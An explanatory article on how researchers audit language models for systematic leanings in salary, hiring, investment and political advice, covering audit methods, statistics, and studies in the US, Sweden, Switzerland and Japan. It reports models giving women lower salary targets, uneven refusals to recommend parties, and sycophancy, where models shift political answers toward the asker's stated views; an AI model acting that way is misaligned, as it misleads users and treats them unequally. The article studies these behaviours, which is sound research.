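# Systematic leanings of language models in policy, hiring and investment advice

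## What is a leaning, and how do audits detect one?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in response to text. People ask them what salary to request, whom to hire, where to invest and which policy is better. Their recommendations often lean consistently in one direction. Researchers look for such a leaning by asking a model the same question repeatedly while changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

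Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, audited the advice four models gave on salary negotiations. They described job candidates with the same qualifications and experience, changed only the first name and pronouns, and asked each model for a target salary 20,000 times. All four models set higher targets for candidates with male names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. When asked to rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate, the models put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men, although the prompts did not mention children or a wish to work from home.

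### How a model arrives at an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how vendors, the companies and laboratories that train and supply models, build them in stages. In pre-training, the vendor runs a very large amount of text through the program, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers whenever it predicts the text badly. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering questions. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it declines to say. The vendor may train it further on chosen examples, or reward the answers that human raters prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. A leaning could enter at either stage, and researchers cannot tell which from an experiment like the one on salaries.

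A language model takes the text a user submits, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The software picks one, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero, it always picks the most likely word. At one, it picks each word with the probability the model computed, which is why *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), an experiment with 20 models, used a temperature of one.

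The choice of temperature matters for an audit. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 55 per cent and "reject" 45 per cent. At temperature zero, it approves in all of a hundred repetitions, which makes a near-tie look like a strong preference. At temperature one, it approves in about 55.

### What counts as a leaning

A leaning is a consistent tilt in a model's recommendations that remains when the researcher holds the relevant facts equal or balances them. An audit is a test that measures a leaning by asking the model many controlled questions.

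A single answer cannot establish a leaning, because the model may answer differently the next time. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, four times each. "Serendipity" made up 41 per cent of all the answers, far too many for chance, and 27 of the models gave it at least once.

A leaning also differs from a factual error. Advice can lean one way even when every statement in it is true. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias even where the individual facts are correct. Errors amount to a leaning only if they run in one direction, so a model that overstates unemployment as often as it understates it is inaccurate but has no leaning.

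Some consistent stances are justified judgements. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) had eight models write about 212 political issues, using a thousand differently phrased requests and sampling five answers to each prompt. On 111 of the issues, most of GPT-4o-mini's answers took the same side. The issues included domestic violence, on which hardly anyone would want a model to be even-handed. The researchers therefore do not regard every consistent stance as undesirable, and their totals should not be read as counts of faults.

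### Tilted compared with what?

An auditor measures a leaning against a standard called the baseline, and the result depends heavily on which baseline is used. In an invented example, a model reads 100 personnel files under men's names and the same 100 under women's names. It advises 60 of the men and 50 of the women to ask for a raise.

If the baseline is equal treatment, the advice is tilted, because the model said yes to 60 men and only 50 women with identical files. If the baseline is what human careers advisers say, and they also said yes to 60 men and 50 women after reading the same files, the model is neutral. Finally, suppose the baseline is established fact, pay records show that 50 of the 100 employees are underpaid, and being underpaid is the right reason to ask for more pay. The model then said yes to the right number of women and to ten men too many.

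All of these baselines have problems. Equal treatment requires deciding which facts are relevant. For example, women may on average care more about flexible hours, so a model that favours flexibility for women may be predicting what they want. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes is discrimination even when the average is accurate, and that the averages themselves partly reflect past workplace norms. This will persuade someone who wants to be advised as an individual more than someone who wants the best guess about a stranger, and further audits will not settle that disagreement.

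An audit that compares a model with humans has to choose which humans to use. OpinionQA, a tool described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, compares models with public opinion polls, but a model that matches the average voter in one country may be well to the left of the average voter in another. Comparing a model's answers with established facts avoids this problem, but only for questions that have a known answer, unlike what the minimum wage should be. AI vendors also lack a common measure of political bias. When Anthropic published its own test of even-handedness, it acknowledged that there was no agreed definition of political bias, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported.

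### How large is the gap, and how certain?

A share of 60 per cent is ten percentage points higher than a share of 50 per cent. It is also 20 per cent higher, because 60 is a fifth more than 50. The two figures differ more when the shares are small. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is an increase of one percentage point, or 100 per cent.

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty. With 100 independent answers in each group and rates of 60% and 50%, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random variation) is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07, or seven points. The ten-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the roughly two needed for significance. With 10,000 answers in each group, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and even a two-point gap is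 significant.

So a statistically significant effect can be small. All four salary gaps that Born and colleagues found would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, yet one is ten times as large as another. The gaps range from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of the models' own answers, which most researchers would call small to medium. We can't use statistics to decide whether a gap of $1,594 matters, because that is a question about salaries.

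Repeating a prompt many times can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten thousand answers to one prompt resemble one another, so they carry less information than answers to ten thousand different prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which treats related answers as a group. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for such tests, the corrected error can be more than three times the ordinary one, and two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

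### Four kinds of audit

The salary experiment was a paired comparison, which changes one detail and keeps the rest the same. The method comes from studies of human employers, in which researchers sent out matched job applications that differed in one randomised characteristic. Auditors still use it in hiring, where it is called the paired-résumé audit. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) applied the method to advice. Across 42 prompt templates, on matters such as negotiating the price of a car, GPT-4 and other models gave worse advice about people whose names suggested women or racial minorities.

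If only the name changes in a paired comparison, the name caused any difference in the results. It is less clear which feature of the name mattered, because names hint at age, class and region as well as race and sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traced an apparent shift in the model Gemma 3 to a single White male name, Greg Baker, which scored 7.67 while the other names, including a second White male name, scored 7.73 to 7.83. An auditor who had used Greg Baker as the only White male name could have reported a racial bias when the effect was specific to that name.

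The result also does not generalize well across tasks. Hiring experiments described in Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* found the reverse of the tilt in the salary advice. In them, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and minority applicants slightly above White men, often by a few percentage points.

A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) gave the model a traveller's request and five hotels, each with seven randomly assigned features of its reputation, and asked it to recommend one. Over many trials, random assignment balances out everything else. A feature's weight is then the difference between how often the model picks hotels with that feature and how often it picks hotels without it. An auditor can compare these weights to see how the model trades one feature off against another,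 which a paired comparison cannot show.

*Left Leaning Models* (2025) used the same design for economic policy, casting the model as, for instance, a trade minister or central bank governor. The weights hold only for the features the researcher included, and the scenarios tend to include little detail. The policy experiment gave the models minimal context, far less than a real minister would have.

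Economic games put the model in a situation with rules and payoffs. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives a larger sum and decides how much to return. People have played these games in laboratories for decades, so audits can compare models with a human baseline. For the trust game, *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* uses a human mean of 0.372 for the share returned. Games can also show how models differ from one another. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek put more money into a common pot than people did, and Qwen put in less.

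These games are a limited test because a model has no money to lose, so it gives up nothing by being generous. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes somewhat closer to a real stake, since its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Even then, a model may play a game differently from how it would advise a player.

The last kind of audit, the questionnaire, is the easiest to run and the most common in politics. The Political Compass Test offers 62 propositions with four answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and converts the replies into a position on an economic and a social axis. A questionnaire covers many topics quickly and allows comparison with people who filled in the same form, but small changes in wording can alter the results. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reworded the opening question in ten near-identical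 ways. GPT-3.5's position on the compass shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020 when it was told to "state" its opinion instead of being asked how it "perceives" the proposition.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out how much of the scatter comes from wording. They ran the test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 configurations, varying the language, the instructions, the order of the options and more. If C is the model's score and s the configuration, then

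Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]).

E[Var(C | s)] is the variation in scores that remains when the configuration is fixed, and it averages out over repeated runs. Var(E[C | s]) is how much the average score varies between configurations, which repeating a single prompt cannot show. Debevc and colleagues also warn against treating the centre of the compass as neutral, because it is not the average of any population and a model that answers at random also ends up there in their design.

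### Opinions and advice

A model that expresses an opinion on a questionnaire may still give different advice when it has a task to do. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. The two can differ greatly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had models describe their own habits, such as caution or wordiness, 30 times. The descriptions were very stable but had almost nothing to do with how human raters judged the same models' answers. The average correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

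Some questionnaires can still be useful. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models about specific behaviours and then gave them a task in the same conversation. Across three tasks, answers and behaviour had a correlation of 0.40, about the same as in people. Questions about broad personality traits predicted nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, which is how people mostly use models, the link held for some behaviours but collapsed for sycophancy, the tendency to adapt an answer to what the asker seems to want.

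Part of the gap between models' stated values and their choices comes from forcing them to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing two values. Those answers made up between 48 and 100 per cent of replies, depending on the model. A question with only two options would have turned them into apparent preferences. Once the researchers set those replies aside, the remaining stated values matched forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better; for Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the match mostly disappeared.

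Swiss citizens vote on actual bills several times a year, which allows a direct test of political leanings. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and asked leading models from the main vendors to vote on 48 real referenda. The models agreed most with the parties of the left on the questionnaire, but with the centre and centre-right on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, though only eight models gave usable votes, too few to rule out a modest link. The formats also differed, with four possible answers on the questionnaire and two on the ballot.

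Barmettler's most likely explanation is that left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals when they are presented as specific bills will move away from the left without any shift in ideology. Grok 4.20 is the extreme case. It voted no on 45 of the 48 referenda, rejecting 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones.

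## Do models take sides on political questions?

In June 2026, the Washington Post put divisive American political questions to six chatbots and sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The share was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 per cent for Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 7 per cent, and all its other answers gave both sides. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers.

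GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer. Both it and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. Grok gave the most right-leaning answers, including on trans rights, where its position matched Musk's. It still gave more left-only answers than right-only ones. The Post labelled 180 answers, 30 per model, so the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer.

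### One-sided answers and short answers

The Post told the models to write at most 30 words, at the level of a 14-year-old, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removed these instructions in steps. It then dropped questions built around a fringe position, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and kept those where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

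| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No writing instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No writing instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Thirty words leave little room to present a second side. The word "essay" may also have led the models to argue for one position, though the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

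A reader commented on the replication that a model could present both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy. A second round of scoring checked for this in the answers from the last row of the table. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 73 per cent showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, and 67 per cent were left of centre overall, though only 11 per cent were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81 per cent were even-handed. The scorers were newer models from the same two vendors, and only a small sample was checked by hand. Realistic questions removed most of the one-sidedness from GPT-5.5's answers, but most of them still leaned left.

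### The same models in Sweden

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they had six models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, write in Swedish about 107 policy proposals. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, and with neutral, positive and negative wordings, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models.

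Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated whether each text supported or opposed the proposal, from +2 for a text that gave only supporting arguments to −2 for one that gave only opposing arguments. A model's position on a proposal, b, is its average rating across the neutrally worded tasks. For 97 of the proposals, the researchers also had each party's position, p, on the same scale, and they measured the distance between a model and a party as

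D = (1/97) Σ |b − p|.

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma concluded that one cannot say the models support any party.

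However, the distance measure can place a model nearest to a party whose views it doesn't favor. The parties' positions are always ±1 or ±2, while a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal. Its distance from a party would then equal the average strength of that party's positions, so the nearest party would be the one with the mildest positions, whatever their direction. OpenAI's model comes close to this case, because on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were balanced.

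The models' scores on single issues are more informative. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the other five models averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. Grok was also tougher than the others on deportation, prison for children and life sentences for teenagers.

Grok scored +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, and the other models also favoured repeal, at +0.79. The other models therefore supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of an existing gender reform, which are opposite causes in Swedish politics. Part of each score probably reflects the models' willingness to argue for whatever the request names. The researchers' example of a neutral request, an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", asks for an argument in favour, and no model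 mostly opposed any proposal under neutral wording. Comparisons between models are safer because all of them received the same requests. The researchers had planned a full human check of the ratings but had not finished it.

### Why the verdicts differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave left-only answers to 70 per cent of the Post's questions but was in the middle of Swedish politics. Both results can be right because Swedish politics is generally to the left of American politics on taxes and welfare, so an argument for publicly funded health care that counts as left-wing in the United States is ordinary in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar study set in the United States, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The language of the question can also affect the answer. In Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large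 Language Models*, models asked about international disputes tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used.

The tasks also differed. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's 30-word answers and the most balanced in the Swedish writing tasks, although the two tests may not have used the same version of the model. The teams also used different baselines, with the Post looking for arguments from both sides and the Swedish study measuring distance from parties.

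Models can also be compared with actual voters. In the Swiss referenda that Barmettler put to the models, GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority vote 98 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.20's only 60 per cent. But the votes took place between 2021 and 2026, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

Grok is to the right of its main rivals in most of these tests, but whether it leans right or left overall varies. In a study by Forum AI, reported in News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. The Post found more left-only than right-only answers from Grok. An analysis quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* found that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right,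 and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four led people away from extreme positions.

### Role play and parliamentary votes

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-played dilemmas on topics such as forming a union at work or a city's decision to protect migrants. Each dilemma had four stages, with increasing pressure to choose. Three language models rated how strongly each answer expressed ten values, five liberal and five conservative, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

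Seven models, from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, had average political scores between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero because its answers varied so much between dilemmas. Under pressure, the models gave firmer answers, but their political scores moved by less than one point on average.

When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, its average score was +15.5, so zero is not the neutral point on this scale. Measured from +15.5, Claude is about 9 points to the left instead of 25, and Grok is 23 points to the right. With 20 dilemmas and a standard deviation of 31, Grok's standard error is about 7 points, so its 23-point gap is clearly significant. This correction reverses the conclusion about Grok, but it is rough because it depends on a single balanced answer.

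Using parliamentary records avoids the need for judges. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They showed the models only the part of each Dutch or Norwegian motion that proposes action, to keep persuasive wording from influencing the votes. They also used the parties' votes to estimate how voting patterns correspond to the positions political scientists assign to parties, and then used that relationship to assign positions to the models.

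In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Their positions on the political map were less uniform. In the Netherlands, they were centre-left on economic questions but closer to moderate Christian parties than to progressive ones on social questions. The models were small or old, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 and Llama 3, so these results describe an earlier generation than the models in Barmettler's study, which sided with the centre and centre-right on referenda.

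Agreement with parties also depends on how often a model votes yes, as with Grok in the Swiss referenda. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem. They presented the same motion with and without the name of a party as its sponsor, and calculated

EBI(x) = 100 × (1/n) Σ [R(x, i) − R(–, i)],

where n is the number of motions, R(x, i) is 1 if the model supports motion i when party x sponsors it and 0 if not, and R(–, i) is its vote when no sponsor appears. A negative value means that the party's name costs the motion support.

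GPT-4o mini supported motions less often when they were attributed to right-wing parties in all three countries. GPT-3.5 did the same for the far-right PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. Llama 2, by contrast, was more favourable to motions from almost any Spanish party when the party was named.

### How Americans rate the answers

Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors had Americans of both parties judge the slant of models' answers. According to Khetan and Khetan, the study involved more than 10,000 people and 24 models, and participants rated nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. The researchers then used a prompt to make the models more neutral. According to Harrison (2025), this small change led many models to give answers that more users trusted. The models can therefore write less slanted answers than they do by default.

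With this method, readers judge slant against their own idea of the centre, so it is a good test of whether a chatbot seems fair to its users but not of whether its answers are right. A reader may find an accurate answer slanted because the facts are unwelcome, or trust a vague one because it offends nobody.

### Voting advice in Japan

Some people ask chatbots which party to vote for. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a summary of a Danish study, the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties when asked.

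*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) reports an experiment with 36,300 invented voter profiles, run in the last week before Japan's election of 8 February 2026. The voters differed in gender, region and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, and most also stated an opinion on one of 12 issues. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models to search the web and choose one of eleven parties for these voters. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched the social network X.

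When the voter stated no opinion, the models did not share a leaning to the left. GPT-4o mini and both versions of Grok recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini declined to choose a party in more than half of cases.

A single opinion could greatly change which party the models recommended. If the voter wanted to keep Japan's pacifist constitution unchanged, the Communist Party's share of recommendations rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If the voter wanted to amend it, the Liberal Democrats' share rose by 50 to 68 points. The voter's gender changed the Liberal Democrats' share by at most 7 points. Some left-leaning opinions also had little effect. Wanting to remove the consumption tax on food, or to admit more foreign workers, changed the Communists' share by at most about 7 points in either direction.

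Voting advice is meant to match voters with parties that share their views, but that does not explain why the models kept choosing the Communists when two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on the constitution and nuclear power. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources the models could read. The Communist Party leaves its website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, open to AI systems, while major Japanese news organisations block them. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the most-cited type of source in 42 per cent of GPT-5 mini's answers. Some models also classified party pages as journalism, although the researchers do not count this as a clear error because *Akahata* looks so much like an ordinary newspaper.

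This explanation fits some models better than others. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet one of them showed the largest shift towards the Communists. Gemini almost never gave links, so its citations show little about what it read. Miyazaki and Hall caution that the citations do not explain why the models differ. The pattern also appeared in March 2026 in the more powerful GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6.

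Refusing to answer is not always neutral either. GPT-5 mini declined to recommend a party to 21 per cent of voters with right-leaning opinions and 16 per cent of those with left-leaning ones. It declined for 38 per cent of voters who opposed admitting more foreign workers. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. Such refusals prevent a quiz from placing a model politically, but they are little guide to how it would answer a voter.

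### How vendors test themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from an angry liberal's to an angry conservative's. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. An answer counts as biased if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the tested model's own, covers only one side or refuses without good reason.

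The GPT-5 models were about 30 per cent less biased than their predecessors by this measure. Angry liberal questions made answers less objective than angry conservative ones did. The overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT leans left. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. The test excludes web search, which Miyazaki and Hall blame for the advice in Japan.

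Anthropic's test gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides, and a Claude model compares the two answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* reported scores of 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Llama 4. A separate measure is how often an answer acknowledges opposing views, which a model may rarely do even if it treats both sides alike. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 per cent, below Grok 4 and Llama 4.

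In both tests, the vendor chose the questions, defined bias and supplied the grader. The vendor can also train its next model to do well on its own test. Even a grader chosen in good faith may misplace the political centre, as the judges in *PoliticsBench* did when they scored a balanced answer as left-leaning. Anthropic published its questions, grading instructions and method, so outsiders can repeat its test with another grader.

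### Is the left-leaning answer sometimes just the accurate one?

The Decoder objects that the labels "left" and "right" may be too simple. On some topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, and a chatbot that defended it for the sake of balance would misinform people. The replication gives the example of tariffs. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it. If a party changes its position while the evidence stays the same, a model whose answers match the evidence will seem to move towards the other party.

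This is a good reason not to treat every left-only answer as a fault, but it applies to only some of the questions. Evidence can help show whether the death penalty deters murder, but not whether the state should execute murderers. Disputes about what counts as a human right are also partly about values. Two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers were still left of centre after the replication dropped the fringe questions, though evidence bears on some of the remaining questions too.

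The results of the experiment with party names are harder to explain by accuracy. The evidence for a motion is the same whoever sponsors it, yet GPT-4o mini supported the same text less often when it carried a right-wing party's name. The sponsor could, however, give a clue to what a vaguely worded motion is meant to achieve. Another reader of the replication suggested testing more directly whether models follow evidence and logic as readily when these favour the right as when they favour the left.

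## Does the political leaning depend on who is asking?

Most political audits don't tell the model who is asking. Real users often reveal something about themselves, and models are prone to sycophancy, adapting their answers to what the user seems to want. In a study of the 2024 US election, statements like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" swayed models' answers to varying degrees, Fortune (2025) reported. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found sycophancy outside politics too. In its experiment with 30 decision tasks, a chatbot's first replies tended to agree with the user's leaning in 26 tasks and to disagree in one.

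If a model's answers follow the asker's politics, an audit may partly measure how the model responds to the auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* by changing only who was asking.

### One added sentence

In April 2026, researchers gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, 25 items from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 items from Pew's opinion surveys. For the survey items, the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

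They measured how far each model's answer was from the answers of each party's supporters. Suppose a question has K ordered options, the model picks option a, and a share pⱼ of a party's supporters picked option j. The distance is then

W = Σ pⱼ |j − a| / (K − 1),

which is the average number of steps between the model's answer and the supporters' answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model is closer to the Democrats on a question if W is smaller for Democrats than for Republicans.

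In the first round, the prompts contained only the questions. All six models leaned left on all three tests, and they were closer to the Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of the survey items. The second round used the compass, the quiz and the 500 survey items on which the parties differed most. The questions and options stayed the same, but some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and others named a progressive Democrat instead. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

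| Who is asking | Share of the 500 items on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |

When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, all six models gave answers closer to those of Republicans on most items. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shifted the most. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved to the right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the share of items on which each model was closer to Republicans by at most five points, so an introduction without political content had little effect.

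### Is the default leaning a response to the auditor?

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default leaning is partly sycophancy. On the 30 most partisan items, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. With no description of the asker, the models named the option that Democrats favour 75 per cent of the time. They named it 87 per cent of the time when the asker was described as a progressive Democrat, and 19 per cent for a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of answers, often because of the multiple-choice format. On this reading, describing the asker as progressive changes little because the models already answer as if the asker wants a left-leaning answer.

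A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. A model that is already closer to the Democrats on three-quarters of the items has much less room to move left than right. Using the midpoint of each range in the table, the default share is 73.5 per cent, which leaves 26.5 points above it and 73.5 below. The progressive label raised the share by 15.5 points, or 58 per cent of the available room, and the conservative label lowered it by 45 points, or 61 per cent. By this rough calculation, the two labels had about the same effect relative to the room available.

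Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the average shift in distance was eight times larger to the right than to the left. That ratio is unstable because the leftward shift is small. When they ran the questions four times, the leftward shift averaged zero.

They accept that a ceiling fits the data, and base their case for accommodation on a comparison between models. The models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with a fixed left-wing ideology should have moved less. But with only six models, a correlation of 0.80 just misses the usual threshold for significance. The default score is also part of both measures being correlated, since each model's movement is calculated from it. If all the models ended up at a similar position when answering a conservative, those that started further left would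 have to move more, whatever the reason.

The answers about what the asker wants are also ambiguous, since a model may name the option it would choose anyway. In the open-ended descriptions, the likely asker's average ideology was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint of 4. That doesn't fit well with an asker who wants the Democrats' answer three times out of four.

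In a more direct test on the 30 items, Törnberg and Schimmel replaced the supposed researcher with an asker introduced as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree. The average distance from the Democrats changed by +0.035, −0.008 and +0.032 respectively, compared with +0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the default leaning were mainly an adaptation to a left-leaning academic, the retiree should have received clearly more conservative answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models adapt to a declared conservative, but weak evidence that adaptation to the asker explains the default leaning. Törnberg and Schimmel say they have not shown that the leaning would disappear under a neutral prompt.

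Users who say nothing about their politics get the default answers, which lean left in these tests, whatever the explanation. A habit of agreeing with propositions cannot explain the left lean on the Political Compass Test, because agreement counts as right-wing on 36 of the 62 propositions and left-wing on only 20. A model that agreed with everything would score to the right of centre.

### Playing a conservative or answering one

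A model might also read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer in that role. Törnberg and Schimmel think this almost certainly contributed. Models do change their politics when given a role. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight (downloadable) models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented people. Adding "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions made every model's answers more right-wing and more authoritarian. Adding "left-libertarian" had mixed effects, and three of the four smaller models moved right on economics.

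Llama 3.1 70B was told to play a character, with no mention of the asker's politics. Labelling the character right-authoritarian moved the model's economic score 4.67 points to the right, while labelling it left-libertarian moved the score 1.02 points to the left. A larger shift to the right than to the left is therefore not in itself a sign of sycophancy.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the user. The researchers gave models a short biography of the user, followed by an unchanged question from a national election survey in the United States, Britain or Australia. All eight models with enough usable answers shifted towards the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers given to liberals and answers given to conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48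 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 per cent of the prompts with biographies, and it more often failed to answer conservatives than liberals. An audit that counts only usable answers would miss that difference.

Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same questions using terms favoured by opposing political sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. The terms do not mean exactly the same thing, so some of these reversals may be reasonable responses to a difference in meaning.

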